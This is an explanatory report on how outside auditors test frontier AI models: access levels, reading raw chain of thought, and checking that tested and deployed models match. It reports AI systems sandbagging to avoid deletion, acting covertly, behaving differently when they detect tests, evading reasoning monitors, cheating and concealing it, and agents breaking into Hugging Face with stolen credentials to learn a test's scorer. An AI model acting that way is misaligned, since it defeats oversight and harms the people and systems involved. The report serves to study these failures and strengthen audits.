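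A *custom loss function* also lets the auditor change the training objective. For instance, the loss could reward compliance while penalising any change in the model's answers to ordinary questions, which would help preserve its other skills.

Fine-tuning takes time, computing power and expertise, and an auditor may need several attempts. Charnock and colleagues warn that the training examples could help people misuse models if they leaked. In the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, the options for outside access range from the ordinary filtered product, through disabled filters and helpful-only models, to fine-tuning without safety checks and direct access to the model's internals. No developer that answered in 2026 reported going beyond a helpful-only model. Neither did OpenAI or Zhipu AI in the July 2025 answers that the institute published.

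### Running the auditor's tests in-house

A developer that won't give outsiders an unprotected model can run their tests on it instead. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's biological assessment of GPT-5.5 included 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Such a test can avoid all classifiers and refusals if the developer runs it on a helpful-only model.

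An auditor who receives full transcripts can check them for refusals, grading mistakes and signs of sandbagging, but one who receives only a score has to trust the developer to have used the right model and settings. The auditor also can't follow up an unexpected answer straight away, as the biology panel could. Handing over the questions reveals them to the company whose models they are meant to test. OpenAI itself recommends private or newly written tasks, because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without having the skill.

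When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it used a related method, in which outsiders reviewed tests that OpenAI had designed. Anyone can fine-tune a model with published weights, so OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI said that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to do this, so it shared its methods and the records of its test runs with outside assessors over several weeks. It changed the fine-tuning process in response to their feedback, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

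The reviewers could establish whether the method was sound, but they couldn't find anything that OpenAI's tests weren't designed to detect. This kind of review may still be the best option for tests that need a developer's computing resources, though it has not become routine. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of the nine developers' own dangerous-capability tests and found none for their flagship models.

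### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common scale for describing access. It covers what an auditor can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the auditor has. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests to the model, to earlier versions and to helpful-only versions; read the raw chain of thought; turn classifiers on and off | Standing instructions, subjects covered in training, a description of the safeguards and their measured performance, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days |
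| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune without filters; change how the system picks tokens; see log-probabilities and classifier responses | Tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, detailed descriptions of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | See and change internal signals; fine-tune with a custom loss function; test the classifiers directly | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

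Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the test. They argue that developers could already offer AL2 with little security risk. They know of no case in which outside evaluators have tried white-box access on a model whose weights are secret.

The scale ranks access by how much of a model an auditor can see, not by how much harm the access could do. Access to a helpful-only model is AL1 because the auditor only sends requests and reads answers, but an attacker would find that model far more useful than the log-probabilities that come with AL2. It would be a serious mistake for a developer to treat AL1 as the safe level and protect it least.

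Papers also define the levels differently. Hurel and colleagues adopted the scale in their RUSI paper of May 2026, but they moved the raw chain of thought and the standing instructions from AL1, where Charnock and colleagues had put them, to AL2. Their table doesn't mention helpful-only models. So when an auditor reports having had "AL1 access", readers can't tell whether that included the model's raw chain of thought. Until people agree on one version of the scale, a report is clearer if it lists what the auditor could access.

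### What developers have given in practice

The table compares documented cases, most of them from developers' own answers to the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 and to its 2026 survey. The length for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues, and the details for GPT-6 Astra come from its system card and AISI's published results. "CAISI" is the US government's testing centre.

| Developer and model | Reported | Outside testers | Fullest access reported | Longest access reported |
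|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Pre-release version | About a week |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | November 2025 | Panel of biology experts | Helpful-only model | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Late 2025 | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, AISI, CAISI and others | Helpful-only model | 2–3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late 2025 | Not named | Filters off | 3–5 weeks |
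| xAI, Grok-4 | Late 2025 | Not named | Helpful-only model | Over 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Late 2025 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Helpful-only model | Not given |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | July 2026 | AISI | Pre-release versions, with full chain of thought for behavioural tests | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, AISI, CAISI | Helpful-only model | 2–3 weeks |
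| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | July 2026 | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters off for the tester's field | 2–3 weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | July 2026 | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others | Helpful-only model | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | Raw chain of thought, for two days | 3 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | AISI | Cyber classifiers off | Too short for some planned tests |

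The survey answers probably make access look more generous than it was for most testers. The institute asked developers to report the highest level of access any tester received and, separately, the longest period any tester had access. One organisation might have had a helpful-only model for two days while another had the filtered product for three weeks, and the developer could truthfully report "helpful-only" and "more than two weeks". The questionnaire also has a single option for helpful-only models and base models. A base model has had no post-training, so it tends to continue a text instead of following instructions and is much harder to test than a helpful-only model.

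The longest reported periods of outside access are the hardest to check. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok-4 but did not name any testers. Using published evaluation reports, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days (four weeks).

They say in one place that testers had access to Sonnet 4.5 for one week, and in another that it was less than a week. The Future of Life Institute says AISI received its early version on 22 September 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that fail, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, credited Anthropic for disclosing how little time its outside testers had with Opus 4.6, but thought it too little for meaningful tests.

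Even a fully unprotected model can look weaker than it is if the auditor can't run it for long enough. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they gave outside testers higher usage limits than ordinary customers get, but still capped their use. In one of AISI's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and OpenAI notes that performance was still improving at the highest budget. A tester with a helpful-only model and a tight cap would have reported a lower figure, and there would have been no refusals to indicate that it was too low.

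Most of these arrangements fall short even of AL1, as Charnock and colleagues define it. Several developers supplied the helpful-only models that AL1 calls for, but two to three weeks of access is well under its minimum of 20 business days, which comes from the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

Access did not clearly improve between the two surveys. Google DeepMind's longest period of access fell from 3–5 weeks to 2–3 weeks. Z.ai, which had reported giving a Chinese government-linked institute a helpful-only version of GLM-4.6, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. The index found no details of such testing for xAI's Grok 4.1 or the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. This is weaker evidence than Z.ai's direct answer, since these companies may have commissioned testing without publishing the details. xAI,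 at least, had a suitable model to give outside testers, since it reported using versions of Grok 4.1 with the safeguards removed in its own tests.

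## How is hidden reasoning shown to auditors?

A helpful-only model gives auditors the answers that the public product refuses to give. Auditors also want to know how a model reached an answer, so some developers let some auditors read the raw chain of thought.

### What users get instead

Users get nothing, a summary or an encrypted block in place of the model's raw reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the logs that Anthropic's coding tool had saved on his computer. He found only a 600-character encrypted signature where he expected the model's reasoning.

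In its guide to reasoning summaries, Anthropic says that a summary preserves the key ideas, that its first few lines are more detailed than the rest, and that the summarising method may change. Such a summary is probably good enough for a customer who wants to see roughly how Claude approached a problem. But an auditor who compares summaries from different months might be measuring a change in the summariser rather than in the model.

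A summary can also leave out remarks that don't help to solve the task. In one test, GPT-5 noted in passing that it recognised the exercise as one of METR's. An auditor would want to see that remark, but a summariser that keeps only the key ideas could reasonably drop it. A summary may also remove odd wording. METR found unusual language in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, such as "code illusions" in a passage about possibly invalid solutions. A fluent summary would probably replace this with ordinary wording, and the auditor wouldn't learn that the reasoning was becoming harder to read.

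The encrypted block preserves the model's full reasoning, but outside researchers can't read it, and some can't run experiments that keep the reasoning fixed and vary what came before it. For some accounts, Anthropic returns an error if a customer changes the earlier instructions or messages but keeps the block that followed them. The customer can continue without the block, but the model then can't see its earlier reasoning.

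### Charges for reasoning that customers can't see

Anthropic charges for the full reasoning rather than the summary, so customers are billed for more tokens than they can see. Suppose a customer receives a 500-token answer and a bill for 8,500 output tokens. The hidden reasoning should be 8,000 tokens long. If it were actually 7,000, the customer would have paid for 1,000 tokens that were never generated, and would have no way of knowing. This doesn't mean that any developer overcharges.

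Customers might be able to use the size of the encrypted block as a rough check on their bill for reasoning tokens. If McCanna's 600 characters are in Base64, which turns three bytes into four characters, they hold at most 450 bytes, or about 110 tokens of English. A customer billed for thousands of reasoning tokens at that step would have reason to query the charge. The check fails if the developer compresses or pads the text before encrypting it.

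An auditor with the raw text could recount the tokens in a random sample of responses. If 5% of the counts were wrong, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong count. The developer could also send each customer a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden reasoning along with the answer. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the text changes, so the auditor could use it to detect whether the developer had replaced the text after learning which responses were in the sample.

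Recounting the tokens would show that they existed, but not that they were needed, so a developer could still charge for padding. An auditor who read the text would notice obvious nonsense, but would find it much harder to challenge reasoning that is merely longer than necessary.

### How auditors get the original

The most flexible arrangement is an endpoint that returns the reasoning along with the answer, because the auditor can run new tests and read the results immediately. METR had one for its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received an early version of the model on 4 November, an endpoint with visible reasoning the next day, and a second version on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second version was final, but said a day later that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report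 on 14 November.

The endpoints with visible reasoning did not have zero data retention, so OpenAI could store what METR sent through them. METR examined the reasoning from only 81 runs and hoped to cover all its main tests in future. An auditor with secret test questions has good reason to limit its use of such endpoints, though METR doesn't say this is why it examined so few runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) again had access to raw reasoning through the API, this time for GPT-5.6 Sol.

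A developer can also export transcripts of past runs or have auditors read them on its premises. Neither arrangement on its own lets auditors run new tests on the model. But after an incident, the old transcripts are the evidence, and auditors on site can ask staff how they collected the transcripts.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR evaluated GPT-5 for three weeks in 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, METR could read the model's reasoning in some assessments and received all the key background information it asked for. METR examined whether GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, seriously mislead researchers or sabotage their work, or copy itself and keep running outside human control. METR tentatively judged all of these unlikely.

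METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a plausible range from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. This is reassuring only if GPT-5 was trying, so METR ran a monitor based on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, over the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that AI review of the reasoning detected many cases of cheating, so such review could find misconduct when the model wrote about it.

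If a share *p* of runs contained visible sandbagging, the chance of finding none in 789 independent runs would be (1 − *p*)^789. This chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.4%, so METR could rule out frequent sandbagging if the monitor missed nothing and the model wrote its intentions down. Both assumptions are optimistic. A later METR monitor, based on GPT-5, caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. For the 81 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same calculation gives a much weaker limit of about 3.6%.

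People who read the traces themselves found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. GPT-5 identified one METR exercise exactly but misidentified others.

Since the traces couldn't settle everything, METR also asked OpenAI for written assurances:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged GPT-5 to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
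| GPT-5 was unlikely to be far better at sandbagging or sabotage than earlier models | Its measured abilities fitted the trend in computing power, and there was no particular reason to expect its reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR would assume |
| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence against the main results and no technique or tool that drastically improved performance |

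METR said it had not used rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could have deliberately underperformed on its tests. It thought this would have required an unlikely jump in ability, but it based that judgement partly on OpenAI's assurances. METR said it had not independently verified a similar list of assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also noted that if it had found a serious risk in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can do harm before release, either inside the company or after being stolen.

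A developer can also give a false assurance in good faith. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the automated graders that scored some of its recent models during training. A model trained this way could learn to write reasoning that earns a high score from the grader. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the reward-based training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

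OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had little effect. It showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which mostly agreed but noted that even a tiny effect could matter over enough training. OpenAI withheld the amount of training as commercially sensitive, so Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If graders had seen the reasoning in 1.5% of the training and it had changed 1% of the resulting scores, the affected text would come to 1.5 billion tokens.

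OpenAI had partly answered this with experiments. All but one exposed more samples to such pressure than any released model had faced. The experiments didn't test Redwood's main worry, that a model might stop mentioning bad intentions it had rarely mentioned before.

### The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

Auditors got much fuller access to reasoning in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They describe the visits in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

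OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way leaves out agents that knew about the attack but took no part, so it can't show how common participation was. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the same improvised message board. The two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chains of thought. OpenAI also shared the contents of the board, where about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

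The investigators tested how complete this material was by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, however, so they could read only a bit over 90% of the activity.

The raw reasoning was most useful for establishing motive. The message board showed agents sharing stolen credentials and dividing up work. Their reasoning indicated that about 700 of them joined the attack mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It also indicated that these agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned task.

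Nobody could have read all of this in six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 150 hours to read three million tokens, roughly the combined working time of three people over six eight-hour days. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Cyber classifiers interfered with the analysis at first, and OpenAI had to supply a version of Sol without them. It also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

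The AI agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked the work but expected that errors remained. They also couldn't rule out that Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, had been deliberately deceptive.

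The other 95% were copies of an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers as well. The investigators could therefore read the agents' reasoning, but couldn't rerun the model under different conditions to find out why the agents had reasoned that way. The agreed questions also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

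Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticised *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for its small team, its narrow scope and its use of a model that had taken part in the attack. The last criticism seems the easiest to address, by using another developer's model. That model might have made similar mistakes, but there would have been less obvious reason to suspect it of favouring the agents it was reviewing. One commenter defended OpenAI, noting that it had let the investigators return twice when their first data proved inadequate.

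Readers of the published findings saw less of the reasoning than the investigators had. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators, who were independent of OpenAI, paraphrased some of the others.

### How far reasoning can be trusted

Reasoning text often contains evidence that a final answer doesn't. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. o3 worked out all the right answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail. An auditor who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry. Apollo Research could request only a limited amount of GPT-5's reasoning when it tested the model. GPT-5 acted covertly in about 4% of runs, and Apollo found deceptive reasoning before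 the covert acts.

METR also found in 2025 that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it. This suggests that reasoning is most reliable as evidence when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* similarly found that monitors tended to score higher as the reasoning got longer. It calculates a monitor's score by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while random guessing scores 0.25.

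The text can still leave out something that affects the result, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested, known as *evaluation awareness*. O'Brien reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. An auditor therefore can't treat a model's silence as evidence that it took the test for real use. The gap doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 was concealing anything, however, since a model may be able to recognise a test without that thought affecting its work.

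Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, gives better evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's reasoning to see how its behaviour changed. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The reasoning was informative here because changing it changed the behaviour. But the result also means that a model may behave better in a test than it does elsewhere.

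In September 2026, OpenAI said that reasoning had become less useful for monitoring its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

Current models can sometimes evade monitors of their reasoning, though OpenAI says its evidence for Astra comes largely from tests in which the model was told to try. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

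Astra's better record could reflect real improvement, but its less monitorable reasoning makes this harder for an outsider to confirm. In June, METR found that Sol had cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol did so, because a company that could catch this would probably catch worse. It said it might worry more about a model that misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that ordinary pre-release testing couldn't settle whether this had happened, and that auditors would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

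New model designs may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. The experts it spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring models' reasoning valuable but "fragile".

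### The case for access to internals

Apollo argues that auditors should be able to examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing each word. An auditor can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in those numbers, on examples where the model does and doesn't face a test. Anthropic used probes and a tool that turns activations into text to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It found signs of unwritten awareness in Mythos Preview 6.5% of the time, while the model expressed such awareness in writing only 0.8% of the time.

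An auditor can also *steer* a model by strengthening or suppressing such a pattern while the model runs. Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Apollo wants outside auditors to be able to steer models too, and to have access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning and models with fewer safeguards. It suggests they could do the most sensitive work in isolated environments.

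These results are good evidence that reading the reasoning isn't enough, but they don't show that internal measurements are accurate. A probe can respond to something that merely accompanies evaluation awareness, such as the artificial style of many tests. Anthropic used another technique to look for unwritten awareness and found signs of it 16% of the time. The figures may not be comparable, and an auditor would need to know each method's false-alarm rate before relying on either. Steering may also change more than the model's belief about being tested, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect.

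Apollo goes further than its evidence when it says that auditors must assume evaluation awareness always affects black-box results. The o3 experiment shows a large effect, but only for one model in tests designed to provoke covert behaviour. Apollo also tests models for the major developers, so it would use the access it is asking for.

Its proposal for equal access is easier to defend. If a developer relied on activations or steering in its own safety tests, outside auditors would get equivalent access unless the developer could show that the auditors didn't need it or that an alternative worked as well. Auditors could then check the developer's claim with the same tools, even though researchers disagree about how much can be learned from those tools.

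## How can an auditor check that the tested model is the deployed one?

An auditor's findings apply to the public product only if it runs the model that the auditor tested. Auditors mostly rely on the developer's assurance that it does. They can partly check this with little effort by comparing answers from the audit endpoint with answers from the public product, but they can't yet rule out deliberate deception by the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

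### How the match can fail

The tested model and the deployed one can differ in at least five ways, and each could be an error or a deliberate choice.

| What differs | How it could happen by mistake | How it could happen on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor tested an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training) | Training continued after the audit began | The developer supplies a copy with weaker hazardous skills |
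| The product changed after the audit | A routine update goes out and nobody tells the auditor | The developer holds back a change until the audit is over |
| The instructions or tools differ | The audit endpoint lacks the product's standing instructions, web search or memory | The developer adds instructions that make the model more cautious |
| Another model answers | A busy service passes requests to a spare model | A company serves a cheaper model and charges for the better one |
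| Auditors get special treatment | Their accounts keep old settings that nobody updated | The system recognises auditors' requests and handles them differently |

OpenAI's late warning to METR about a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how easily mistakes happen. A provider may also have an innocent reason to substitute one model for another. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of rerouting requests when one version of a model is overloaded. Anthropic has openly announced that its chat application switches to an older model for hazardous questions, so an auditor who compared answers to such questions there would also find two models.

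A model's *harness*, the software that gives it tools and manages its memory during a task, can matter as much as its weights. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness preserved the relevant context as a run got longer. An auditor using a simpler harness would have measured a weaker system, even with identical weights. OpenAI therefore asks outside testers to run at least a baseline through Codex, the coding tool that its customers use.

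Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that auditors who can inspect a model's internals can find harmful capabilities regardless of the deployment settings. Differences in instructions and tools between the tested and deployed models would then matter less, but the auditor would still need to know that the two had the same weights.

Two services can perform differently even if both run the same model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unofficial resellers of well-known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, while the models that resellers offered under that name answered about 37% correctly. Zhang and colleagues treat this gap only as evidence that the services differ, because an unstable service could also cause it. They also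 ran identity checks on 24 endpoints, and 11 failed. They count a failure as evidence of substitution only if the answers match a specific other model, and even then they draw no conclusion about intent.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably have less to gain from swapping models than a reseller whose profit depends on it. If an audit finds a mismatch between the tested and deployed models, it still makes sense to be cautious about alleging a swap, because a forgotten setting is a likely explanation and the auditor could lose its access over a false accusation.

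### Comparing answers from two endpoints

A model's answers vary, so an auditor can't send both endpoints the same prompt and expect identical answers. Cai and colleagues tried to remove the variation by having two open models always pick the most probable token. Across 100 prompts, the output from commercial providers never exactly matched the output from copies the researchers ran themselves, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either, because the answers in their tests usually identified the model's family and developer but gave reliable technical details less than 5% of the time.

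The auditor therefore has to compare the whole spread of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for this:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each from both endpoints, or 250 answers per endpoint.
2. Score the similarity of any two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token.
3. Add the average similarity within the first endpoint's answers to the average within the second's, and subtract twice the average similarity between the two.
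4. Shuffle the answers between the endpoints many times and recalculate the result, to see how large it gets by chance.

If both endpoints serve the same model, answers from different endpoints should be about as similar as answers from the same endpoint, so the result should be near zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 within the first endpoint, 0.32 within the second and 0.25 between them. The result is 0.30 + 0.32 − (2 × 0.25) = 0.12. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.12 or more, the auditor concludes that the endpoints differ.

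Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by adding a hidden watermark or storing the weights less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the median detection rate was 77.4%, but the test was much worse at detecting the smallest loss of precision. When they applied it to commercial services in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the Llama weights that Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

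The method is easy to evade, though. When Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that used a less precise copy of the model for only 20% of requests, the detection rate fell to about 5%, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check which model an endpoint is serving. The test asks the model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with a stored record from a trusted endpoint. Miao and colleagues tested this on 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, substituting each model for every other. For the four models whose costs they studied, the test reached the right verdict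 in more than 99.5% of audits. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus a one-off charge of up to 96 cents to build the record.

These favourites change with the model's instructions, so an unchanged model can fail the audit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as an added neutral instruction. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as a new persona or a long passage of irrelevant text. If the audit endpoint and the product have different standing instructions, a failed audit may not be evidence that the weights differ. The auditor should first ask the developer to make the settings match.

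Other tests use behaviour that changes less with the set-up:

- Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it tends to repeat the same answer, right or wrong, and other models often answer differently. Their test caught all 155 substitutions with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. In a separate trial with six different set-ups, it caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 checks. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.
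- *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses in a given situation, since small changes to a prompt rarely affect that choice. It distinguished all 630 pairs of checkpoints tested.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for honest differences in settings and looks for answers that remain unusual. It met its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest endpoints and detected substitution in 10% of requests from a few hundred samples. It needs local computation to score the answers, which probably means having a copy of the weights. For a secret model, only the developer or someone it trusted could do this.

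Fang and colleagues counted only swaps to cheaper or similarly priced models, because a reseller has no reason to supply a better one. An auditor worries instead that the public has a more capable model than the one tested. The auditor should be able to detect this by recording the public product's answers as the reference and checking whether the audit endpoint reproduces them.

According to Cai and colleagues, log-probabilities would give stronger evidence because they are very sensitive to small changes in the weights. But an auditor who gets them only through the audit endpoint has nothing from the public product to compare them with. In March 2025, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, while Anthropic's returned none.

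### How many samples an auditor needs

A test based on random numbers or obscure facts can show that two endpoints differ, but not whether the difference matters. It could also miss a change that does matter. For example, if the developer loosened a biology classifier after the audit, the model's answers to the test prompts would stay the same. The auditor should therefore also compare the audited behaviour on both endpoints, which usually takes more samples.

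Suppose the audited system answers 50% of a set of borderline chemistry requests, and the auditor wants to know whether the public product answers 55%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of samples needed from each endpoint is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For 50% and 55%, this gives about 7.85 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or 1,560 samples from each endpoint. Larger differences need far fewer samples:

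| Answer rates to tell apart | False-alarm rate | Samples from each endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 5% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 5% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 55% | 0.1% | 3,400 |
| 50% and 52% | 5% | 9,800 |

With 250 samples from each endpoint, an auditor could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. The samples should cover many different requests, because 1,560 repeats of one request would compare the two systems only on that request.

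The last row shows why partial substitution is so hard to detect. Suppose the original model answers 50% of requests and a substitute answers 60%. If the substitute handles a fifth of the traffic, the overall rate rises only to 52%. That difference is a fifth as large as under full substitution, so the auditor needs about 25 times as many samples. Tests that look for more distinctive behaviour need fewer. In simulations, Fang and colleagues could detect substitution 95% of the time when it affected 15% of requests.

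A single check also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend automated monitoring for changes in a product's behaviour or settings. But frequent testing produces false alarms. If an auditor checks an unchanged product every week, and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Lowering the rate to 0.1% cuts that chance to about 5%, but more than doubles the samples needed each week.

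Finding no difference between the tested and deployed models does not prove that they are the same. A test with 80% power misses a real difference of the size it was designed to detect one time in five, and it misses smaller differences more often.

### Linking a helpful-only model to the product

These tests can't show that a helpful-only model matches the deployed one, because the developer made the helpful-only model to behave differently. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 extra examples, and their test usually detected the change after a single pass through them, even when the examples were computer code and the test used text from Wikipedia. Removing refusals could easily change a model more than that training did.

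A helpful-only version of the deployed model should therefore fail the test, but so should a helpful-only version of last year's model, so the auditor can't tell from a failure which of the two it has. If the supposed helpful-only model passed, the auditor would have reason to suspect that its refusals were still in place.

An auditor can instead build a chain of evidence with three links:

1. **Match the safeguarded version to the product.** The developer gives the auditor the ordinary version as well as the helpful-only one. The auditor compares the ordinary version with the public product, using the same instructions and tools. Harmless prompts work best here, because they rarely trigger classifiers that might be on in one system and off in the other.
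2. **Document how the developer made the helpful-only version.** The record should identify the starting checkpoint, what the developer trained it on or left out, how long the training lasted, and any later changes. If the developer branched off before the ordinary model's training was complete, the record should say what the helpful-only version missed.
3. **Compare the two versions on harmless tasks.** The tasks should need skills close to the hazardous ones, such as ordinary laboratory biology or fixing software. If the helpful-only version does about as well as the ordinary one, the change probably hasn't damaged the skills that matter.

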